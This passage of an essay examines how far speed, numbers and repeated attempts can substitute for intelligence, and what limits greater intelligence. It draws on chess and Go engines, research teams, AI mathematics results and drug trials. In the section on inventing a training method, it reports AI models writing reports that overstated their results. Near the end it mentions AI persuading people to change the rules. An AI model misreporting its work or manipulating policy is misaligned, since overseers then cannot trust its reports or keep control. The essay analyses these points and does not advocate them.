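| 4th | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 5th | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 6th | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 7th | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 8th | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Giving the program 256 times as much thinking time added 766 points, an average of 96 per doubling, but the last doubling added only about a third as much as the first. Draws explain only part of this decline. Good chess players often draw, which hides any difference between them. Excluding draws, the copy with more time won almost eight games for every loss in the first match and just over four in the last.

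*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a similar experiment with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, but starts from much less computing. At about 4,300 positions per move, the program played like a club player, with a rating of 1,903. Sixteen times as much computing added 899 points. Near the top of the range, another sixteenfold increase, from 1.1 million to 17.5 million positions, added only 97. Some steps used as few as 100 games, so the individual figures are noisy, but the decline in gains is far too large to be noise.

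Both experiments matched a program against itself, which may exaggerate the gains. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) avoided this by testing a small neural network against a different program, Stockfish 13. The network scored 1,658 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches added 798 points, and it took a thousand times as many to add another 795.

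The best programs now gain even less. In *Time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained between 15 and 37 points from each doubling of time between one second and sixteen, while the gains of Komodo Dragon 2.5 fell from 55 to 34. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass recalls that programs used to gain about 70 points per doubling and says they now gain almost none.

Go may leave more room for improvement. *Modeling Elo Ratings for KataGo 18b and 28b Networks* (chinchangyang, 2024) fitted a formula to games between two versions of KataGo, a leading Go program. The formula gives a gain of about 180 Elo points each time the number of positions searched doubles, for searches of 4 to 512 positions. It uses the same value for every doubling, so it could not have shown whether the gains shrink as searches grow.

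In the same test, KataGo's larger network needed to examine only 332 positions to match the smaller network examining 512, but it took longer over each one. Both needed about 5.1 seconds, so on that computer the larger network's better judgement gave it no advantage over the smaller network's faster search.

### How much speed would close a gap

Suppose that every doubling of speed adds 70 points. A strong club player is about 800 points below the world champion, and would need 800/70, or about 11.4, doublings to catch up:

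2^(800/70) ≈ 2,800

Closing a gap of 1,400 points takes 20 doublings, or a speed-up of about a million times. The estimate from Strangmüller's results depends on what happens after his eighth doubling.

| Value of each doubling | Speed-up for 800 points | Speed-up for 1,400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70 points | 2,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Always 96 points, Komodo's average | 330 | 25,000 |
| Komodo's measured gains, then always 51 | 400 | 1,400,000 |
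| Komodo's measured gains, still shrinking at the same rate | 440 | Impossible |

In the last row, each gain is about 86% of the one before. The gains from all further doublings then add up to a finite number:

766 + 51 × (0.862 + 0.862² + 0.862³ + …) ≈ 766 + 319 = 1,085

On that assumption, Komodo could never rise more than 1,085 points above its starting level. This limit cannot be literally true of chess, because a program that examined every possible game to the end would play perfectly with no judgement. But chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so no computer will ever do this.

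The speed-up also depends on where the weaker player starts. Stockfish 8 gained 1,399 points from about 4,100 times as much computing because it started with so little. An equal gain for a program that already searches millions of positions would take far more computing, if any increase in speed could achieve it. Ratings are also less reliable for measuring such large gaps, and Stockfish developers warn that Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare.

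Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured more directly how well thinking time can substitute for ability. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A network trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much computing during the game. But each network's rating levelled off as it searched further, so thinking time could replace training only up to a limit, which differed between networks.

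Jones also found that a network with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. A player has the same chance of winning a toy game in which the highest random number wins and that player draws twice as many numbers as the opponent. Perhaps a stronger Hex player just has more strategies to pick from, in which case numbers would replace ability. Jones accepts that the resemblance might be a coincidence.

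### Processors that work side by side

Chess programs can also divide a search among several processor threads, much as workers share a job. According to *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, eight threads are 327 points stronger than one, but 66 points weaker than a single thread given eight times as long.

Braun explains that parallel search loses strength because each searcher has to choose what to examine next before the others' results are in, and so sometimes picks a worse line than a single searcher would. KataGo's documentation has a formula for this loss. With 16 threads, it gives a loss of 112 points for a search of 800 positions and about 24 points for 8,800. The formula is old, and chinchangyang doubts that it fits current versions of the program. If it is roughly right, extra searchers come closer to replacing extra time in larger searches.

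Threads in a chess program share a memory, which avoids the misunderstandings that occur between human colleagues, so human teams probably lose more efficiency by working in parallel. Researchers must also agree on how to divide a problem, whereas the rules of chess already define the possible moves.

### People on a faster clock

People also play worse when they have less time. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimates a player's strength from the moves alone, by comparing them with those chosen by strong chess programs. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), he reported that leading players lost 200 to 210 rating points with about a quarter of the usual time, or roughly 100 for each halving of the time. At the World Rapid championships, where they had 10 minutes less than that, they lost 280 to 290.

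Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the difference between very fast and slow chess at about 600 rating points for strong players, compared with a usual estimate of 500. In a 60-move game, each player has about five minutes in very fast chess and two hours in slow chess. That is 4.6 doublings of thinking time, so each doubling is worth 110 to 130 points, close to what Komodo gained at first.

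Nobody knows whether people would keep gaining at that rate. If Vinge was right that a mind of fixed capacity eventually repeats itself, the gains would stop.

Extra time may also help able people most. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied 24.6 million chess positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments. All were endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. Stronger players benefited more from additional time than weaker ones, but the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than either skill or time did. If this holds outside chess, speeding up a mediocre thinker would help less than speeding up an expert, and neither would help much on a sufficiently hard problem.

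### Matches with a head start

The best chess programs are now so much stronger than people that people need extra pieces as well as extra time to compete. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to play with pieces missing.

In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The organisers estimate that a fair match at this handicap would need an opponent rated about 2,400. If Leela gave up a knight instead of a rook, the opponent would need a rating of about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

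Even the best human players struggle at faster speeds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Of the grandmasters and international masters who played it with three minutes plus a second per move, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14.

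Slower games narrow the gap between humans and engines. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports 14 games that the grandmaster Awonder Liang played against the engine with an extra knight. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played with three minutes plus two seconds per move. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three. Four games are too few to measure the effect of time, but his better results in them are consistent with the larger studies.

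In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started each game with two extra stones, a lead of about 17 points. He had five hours plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second he set out to protect his lead and won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026).

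The second game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes and took 299 moves. If KataGo used all its time, Shin averaged about 96 seconds per move, nearly five times as long as the program. It is unclear from the match how much of his success came from the extra time and how much from the handicap stones.

These matches show how much a better player can recover from a bad position, and that a large enough head start beats any amount of skill. They do not show that time can replace ability, because an extra rook or a 17-point lead does not make a person think better. Outside games, a company or government with money, allies and legal authority might have a similar lead over a cleverer machine, but nobody knows how large that lead would be.

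### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the game online and voted on their moves, with 24 hours for each one. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The World Team played far better than its average member could have. But four young experts advised it, and many members used chess programs. Much of the best analysis came from a few strong players, above all the 15-year-old Irina Krush, whose suggestions the others often followed. The crowd may have contributed mainly by recognising good analysis, in which case a dozen strong players might have done as well as 50,000 people. Both sides also had far more time than in a tournament game. One game is not enough to separate the effects of numbers, experts,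 computers and time.

### Group size in research and forecasting

Experiments with human teams are usually much smaller. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Andrew Mao and colleagues asked 47 teams of 1 to 32 people to map the effects of a disaster from online messages. People in teams worked less hard than people on their own. The largest teams still did better than the same number of people working separately because they collaborated more, though mapping reports is easy to divide among people.

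In research, the returns are lower. In *Research groups: How big should they be?* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker studied 398 leaders of life-science groups in Britain. Groups twice as large published more papers, but fewer than twice as many, and the link between size and citations was extremely weak. The three researchers concluded that funders would get more from many small groups than from a few large ones, unless junior researchers cost less than a fifth as much as a leader.

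Larger teams may also produce a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it drew on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. This might mean that adding people makes new ideas less likely, or that developing an existing idea, such as by building a particle detector, takes more people.

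Forecasting provides a fairer test, because organisers can assign people to groups at random and later check their answers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a tournament on world events in which teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. The organisers then put the best 2% of forecasters into teams together, where they became about 50% more accurate. This second comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that who is on a team matters at least as much as its size.

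Historical data on scientific progress are harder to interpret. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* calculated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. A physicist replied that experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had become much harder within a few years. If problems get harder as the number of scientists grows, output per scientist can fall even though each extra person helps.

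None of these studies compares a large group with a single, far more able mind, because no such mind was available. They can show how quickly the benefit of adding people declines, but not whether a group would ever match a mind better than its best member.

### Many attempts by a weaker AI model

AI models make that comparison possible, because researchers can run a weak model thousands of times and compare it with one attempt by a strong one. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

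1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about three million attempts, and if it is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an inexpensive model real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from stronger models at the time was 43%. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Runze Liu and colleagues found that a small model could beat one more than a hundred times its size on two sets of mathematics problems. The small model tried many lines of reasoning and relied on a separate scoring model to pick out the promising ones.

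Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. The training had apparently made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and extra attempts could also find those solutions. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, let models solve problems that the original could not solve even with many attempts.

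Somebody or something also has to recognise the right answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose that on each attempt a weak model has a 2% chance of writing a correct program and a 1% chance of writing a faulty one that the tests miss. The first program to pass will be correct two-thirds of the time:

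0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 67%

More attempts cannot raise this figure. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead no matter how many times the weaker one tries, unless the tests improve.

Longer reasoning has limits too. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, for example because irrelevant details distracted them. Those models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but newer models also gain unevenly from extra thinking, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

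Extra attempts, which help in some cases, are getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same money would buy about a thousand times as many attempts after five years. They also consider that steady gains in capability may require exponentially more computing, as happens in chess when each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. The chess programs gained fewer points from later doublings.

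These experiments use problems with known answers that a program can check. They provide little evidence about tasks such as writing a law or choosing a research question, where people would have to judge each of ten thousand attempts.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the field best suited to repeated attempts, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. OpenAI published its October 2026 results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems in 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the model received most of the problems in a single prompt.

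The success rate of about 9% could reflect two very different kinds of ability. The model may have had a 9% chance on every problem, and then ten independent attempts at each would solve about 62% of them. Or it may always solve those 372 and never the others, and then more attempts would add nothing. Its actual ability is probably somewhere between the two. OpenAI could find out by running the same model on the same problems again.

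Most problems had only one prompt each, but a model can try many approaches within a single answer. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimated that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, and Aschenbrenner guessed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. If both are right, the model did the equivalent of 1 to 21 months of full-time human thinking per result. A mathematician might easily spend that long on a problem, so the amount of thinking is a poor explanation for results on problems that specialists had already studied for longer. The model may have had better ideas, or it may have combined known methods from distant fields that no specialist had thought to combine. Both estimates are very rough, so this is only suggestive.

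The wider count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* supports the same conclusion. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, most of them had already attracted a great deal of human effort. A modest increase in human attempts would not have produced such a jump.

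A very large increase in time or numbers might have produced the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. If AI systems were mainly searching faster, one might expect them to be especially good at finding counterexamples, since a search can often find a single case that disproves a conjecture. The figures are therefore evidence against the crudest kind of search, though a machine could also find proofs by trying thousands of combinations of known techniques. Models became more capable and more numerous in the same months, and the count cannot separate the two effects. It also doesn't show how well the same systems would do at work without a precise question and a checkable answer.

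### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI models could invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes the test, in which the models had to match a method that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

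Here, many fast steps did not make up for what was missing. It may have been a good idea, or the judgement to tell a promising result from noise. The overstated reports suggest that this judgement was weak. It may also have been computing power for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considered the most important bottleneck.

The comparison also favored humans, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, from a field in which many researchers try ideas that fail. A fair contest would give a human team the same budget and no knowledge of the answer, and many such teams might also score 15% or less. One task cannot show how good models are at research in general, but Epoch AI could learn more from this one by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred times the budget. If its score stayed near 15%, a lack of attempts would no longer plausibly explain it.

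## Limits on what greater intelligence can achieve

A more intelligent model than GPT-5.6 Sol would have brought better ideas to Epoch AI's test, but on the same budget it might still have been unable to run enough experiments. A machine's lead over people in thinking can therefore differ greatly from its lead in how much it gets done.

If a brilliant gardener and an ordinary one both sow tomatoes in April, the brilliant one may harvest twice as many, but both will have to wait until about July to eat any.

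Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the prediction that AI will soon far surpass the most capable humans from the prediction that it will transform the world very shortly afterwards. People who find talk of superintelligence overblown often dispute only the second prediction.

### Amodei's limiting factors

An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots adds little. Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* to introduce the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people or machines can achieve by adding intelligence while everything else stays fixed. He lists five things that could hold back his country of geniuses:

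- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
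- **Complexity.** Some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work. His examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei regards only the physical laws as absolute limits. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other four limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with work on cells in a dish, or by helping to improve the clinical trial system.

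Dario Amodei predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten averages 100 a year, because his concern is how long each discovery takes rather than the total amount of progress. If a discovery requires five consecutive rounds of experiments, and each round takes six months, it takes at least two and a half years. A thousand teams working in parallel could still make a thousand such discoveries in that time.

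Amodei put the case more strongly in *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?*, an interview with Ross Douthat published in the New York Times on 12 February 2026. He said that chess and Go have an extremely high ceiling for intelligence, but that the real world has "a lot of limiters". He therefore doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses at problems such as curing disease.

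He also told Douthat that an AI with no concern for people might go to Mars, fill it with automated factories and build its own society. The AI he wants has to improve human society, which can change only so fast if it is to change humanely. Part of his argument is therefore about what people should want from AI. In listing human constraints, he also assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people, so the list is little reassurance about one that does neither.

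### Whether thinking can replace other things

The returns to intelligence level off if thinking cannot replace the experiments, machines and permissions that a project also needs. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence and *W* the amount of everything else, and set both to 1 today. If neither can easily replace the other, a simple formula for output is:

output = 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*W*)

If they can easily replace each other, it might instead be:

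output = ((√*I* + √*W*) / 2)²

Both formulas give an output of 1 today. The table shows what happens when intelligence grows and *W* does not.

| Intelligence | Output if thinking is a poor replacement | Output if thinking is a good replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | About 250,000 |

When thinking is a poor replacement for *W*, output can never exceed 2*W*, much as Amdahl's law limits the benefit of faster thinking. A clever machine would then do best to raise *W* by building more laboratories or robots. The right formula can also change over time. Aircraft designers, for example, once had to test almost everything in wind tunnels, and now do much of that work on computers.

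Discoveries may also become harder to make as a field advances. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that the more anyone knows, the harder it becomes to learn more, though he acknowledges that OpenAI's models went from grade-school arithmetic to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, in about three years. How much this matters depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Suppose a new machine can make discoveries a million times as hard as those people can make. It gets about 20 discoveries further than people do if each is twice as hard as the last, and about 1,400 further if each is 1% harder.

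### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the limits to hold AI back for longer than Amodei does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They divide progress into inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, each with its own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Better generators would not have helped much, because the owners had to learn a new way to run a factory.

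Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Amodei, also doubt that the gap in thinking between AI and people will be large for many of the tasks people care about. They call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better at chess. But Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining error in election forecasts comes from chance, so trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams with simple software.

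Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while a forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. Perfect judgement improves the expected score by only 0.01 because the remaining error comes from chance.

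This example assumes that nobody could know more. If a better forecaster found evidence in the polls that raised its estimate of the candidate's probability of winning to 95%, its expected score would fall to about 0.05. Whether people are close to the limit depends on how much of what looks like chance is ignorance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. A forecasting tournament between leading models and trained teams could settle the question for elections.

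Narayanan and Kapoor have since specified more clearly what would change their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems improving themselves. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. AI proved famous theorems in 2026 while most people's daily lives changed little. This fits his view, but daily life might also look like this shortly before a rapid transformation.

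Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that identifying a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. They write that people who expect superintelligence to transform everything tend to ignore bottlenecks, while people who want to protect existing institutions tend to treat bottlenecks as permanent. Their example of ignoring bottlenecks is the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, which they link to Amodei's essay. The link is unfair to Amodei, because much of his essay is about bottlenecks. He differs from Kapoor and colleagues mainly in how quickly he expects AI to get past them.

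### Limits that no mind can escape

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence. The examples here are simplified.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing it takes energy |
| Real time | An experiment on ageing takes years if nobody can simulate it accurately enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building a factory takes time, energy and materials |
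| Incomplete information | Nobody can work out from pure thought which cards an opponent holds |
| Computational complexity | Some problems need far more steps as they get larger |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

Some of these limits are so far above human ability that they hardly matter to the comparison. At room temperature, physics requires at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information. A gigawatt could therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second. A million AI chips of the early 2020s use about that much power to perform 10^21 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would still allow a 350,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

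Limits from computational complexity can also look more severe than they are. A driver who has to visit 30 towns and return to the first has about 4.4 × 10^30 possible routes. At 10^21 routes a second, checking them all would take 140 years. But good programs rule out vast numbers of routes without checking them. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one existed. Genewein and colleagues point out that limits of this kind often apply only to the hardest cases, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work.

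A supposed limit may also turn out to be wrong. In 2026, AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about the minimum number of steps needed to solve certain problems.

According to Genewein and colleagues, it is not easy to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750. The answers depend on facts about bodies and the atmosphere that nobody yet knows.

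### How far ahead anyone can see

Weather forecasting is a case where people can calculate how little a better mind would gain. The weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring it today grow exponentially. If λ is the rate at which errors grow, a forecast stays useful for this long:

forecast horizon = (1/λ) × ln(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose errors grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, every day, so that λ is 1 per day. A forecaster who measures temperatures to within 0.1 degrees and accepts errors of up to 3 degrees can see 3.4 days ahead:

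ln(3 / 0.1) ≈ 3.4 days

With instruments a thousand times more precise, the forecaster can see 10.3 days ahead:

ln(3 / 0.0001) ≈ 10.3 days

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.9 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 6.9 more. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would have to measure about 10^157 times more precisely than at first, which no instrument could do. Real weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in precision would add less time than the one before.

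The formula assumes that the forecaster understands perfectly how the weather works. Real forecasts also go wrong because of errors in the forecaster's model of the atmosphere, and a more intelligent forecaster could reduce those errors.

In other chaotic systems, the limit is too far in the future to matter for most purposes. Errors in predicting the orbits of the planets, for example, take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of *e*. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 35 million years.

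*The Power of Intelligence* argues that there is also a limit to how well a human brain's behavior can be predicted, so even unlimited thinking would not bring unlimited skill in the world. There probably is such a limit on predicting exactly what someone will be thinking next month. But a good salesperson sells cars without any such prediction, by watching how a customer reacts and adjusting. A machine might likewise influence people far better than any person does without being able to forecast their thoughts. Similarly, people can build a roof to keep out rain without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next spring.

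### Needing fewer experiments

People who expect high returns to intelligence argue that a better mind would need fewer experiments than human scientists do. The known laws of physics fit in a very short description, and in principle they determine most of chemistry and biology. Scientists often run experiments in place of calculations that would take too long. But nobody could work out from these laws alone which of the many possible kinds of living thing evolved on Earth, so even someone with a perfect understanding of physics would need to examine a dog to learn much about dogs. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from the data that people have already collected.

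A better mind could also choose its experiments more carefully. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and that each test takes a month. A scientist who tests one compound at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A cleverer scientist could find the compound in one month by testing ten mixtures at the same time. The scientist labels the compounds with ten-digit binary numbers from 0 to 999, then puts every compound with a 1 as its first digit in the first mixture, every compound with a 1 as its second digit in the second, and so on. If the compounds do not interfere with each other, the right compound's number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that does not.

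Nine such yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible patterns of results, too few to distinguish 1,000 compounds, so any mind would need more tests unless it already had evidence against some of the compounds. If existing data had ruled out all but eight, three tests would be enough. But the mind would still have to wait a month for the bacteria to respond, however well it chose its tests.

The scientist who tested one compound at a time was nowhere near the limit that does exist. This does not prove that human science as a whole is far from its limits, because human scientists already know how to test mixtures. But it does show that knowing a limit exists is little help in judging how much room there is below it. Amodei similarly concedes in a footnote that AI may design better experiments and learn more from each round.

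### Developing a drug

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that clinical trials hold medicine back more than a shortage of ideas does. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Spending billions on faster laboratory research does not shorten the trials. Trials also produce data about human bodies that researchers cannot get any other way, and that AI models would need in order to improve.

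Teslo supports this with Eroom's law, which says that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen for decades despite far more powerful scientific tools. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because tools can improve without judgement improving, and companies may have found the easier drugs first. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics has helped researchers predict which drugs will work. This supports the view that better thinking would help. The decline also eased because companies turned to cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often demand less evidence.

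In his 2024 essay, Amodei had argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge trial to distinguish so small a benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients required:

patients in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

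| Size of the effect, *d* | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 16 |

A trial of a drug that is five times as effective needs a twenty-fifth as many patients. If hospitals can recruit 20 patients a month, a trial of a weak drug with 400 patients in each of two groups will take 40 months to fill. A trial of the stronger drug with 16 patients in each group will take less than two months. A mind that invented much better drugs would therefore shorten trials without any change in the law.

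But small trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes a side effect in one patient in a thousand, there is a 98% chance that none of the 16 people who take it will have that side effect. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, researchers would have to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Some harms also take years to appear. A machine that understood the body well enough could predict these harms, but regulators would need good reasons to trust its predictions, and trials are the obvious way to get them.

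The COVID vaccines support both sides of the argument. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so faster thinking at that stage would have saved almost no time. Amodei notes that regulators took nine months to approve the first vaccines of this type and thinks they arguably should have taken about two. But Moderna could work so quickly because researchers had already spent decades developing the method, often with little support from other scientists. If better judges of ideas had backed the method sooner, it might have been ready for earlier epidemics.

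In other cases the science already exists. In 2025 doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. According to Teslo, the scientists involved know how to make similar treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs are too high, partly because of regulation. A more intelligent machine might find a cheaper way to meet the regulatory requirements, or governments could relax them without help from AI.

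Teslo cites China as evidence that faster trials make a difference. A decade ago, none of the large Western drug companies' licensing deals were with Chinese companies, and now more than half are. China also has many more trained scientists than it used to, so trials may explain only part of the rise. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study questions like this, including how much testing computer simulation could replace and how regulators might work differently.

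### What each disagreement is about

Some of these disputes are about how far thinking can improve beyond the human level. Examples are whether a machine could design drugs five times as effective as those people design, and whether it could find patterns in election polls that trained teams miss. Researchers can investigate such questions by giving people and machines the same data and comparing the results.

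Other disputes depend on facts about the world that would be the same however intelligent the machine was, such as how quickly errors grow in the atmosphere, how many rounds of experiments a discovery takes and how much existing data reveal about the body. Perhaps no drug could be five times as effective against a particular cancer, because the cancer's cells are too similar to healthy ones. Amodei and his critics cannot settle these questions by arguing about how intelligent AI will become.

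How long a drug trial takes depends partly on what society will permit. A government could approve drugs after testing them on 32 people, and would then discover rare side effects in the general population. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people weigh those harms against the deaths of patients waiting for approval.

Greater intelligence may weaken this last kind of limit. Teslo told a man from an AI company that regulation and trials would hold medicine back, and compared this with housing, which has become more expensive for lack of political will rather than technology. The man answered that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, and so presumably able to change the rules itself. If he was right about persuasion, laws and habits would slow a superintelligence much less than they slow human experts. People would then have to decide whether to let a machine use that ability on them.
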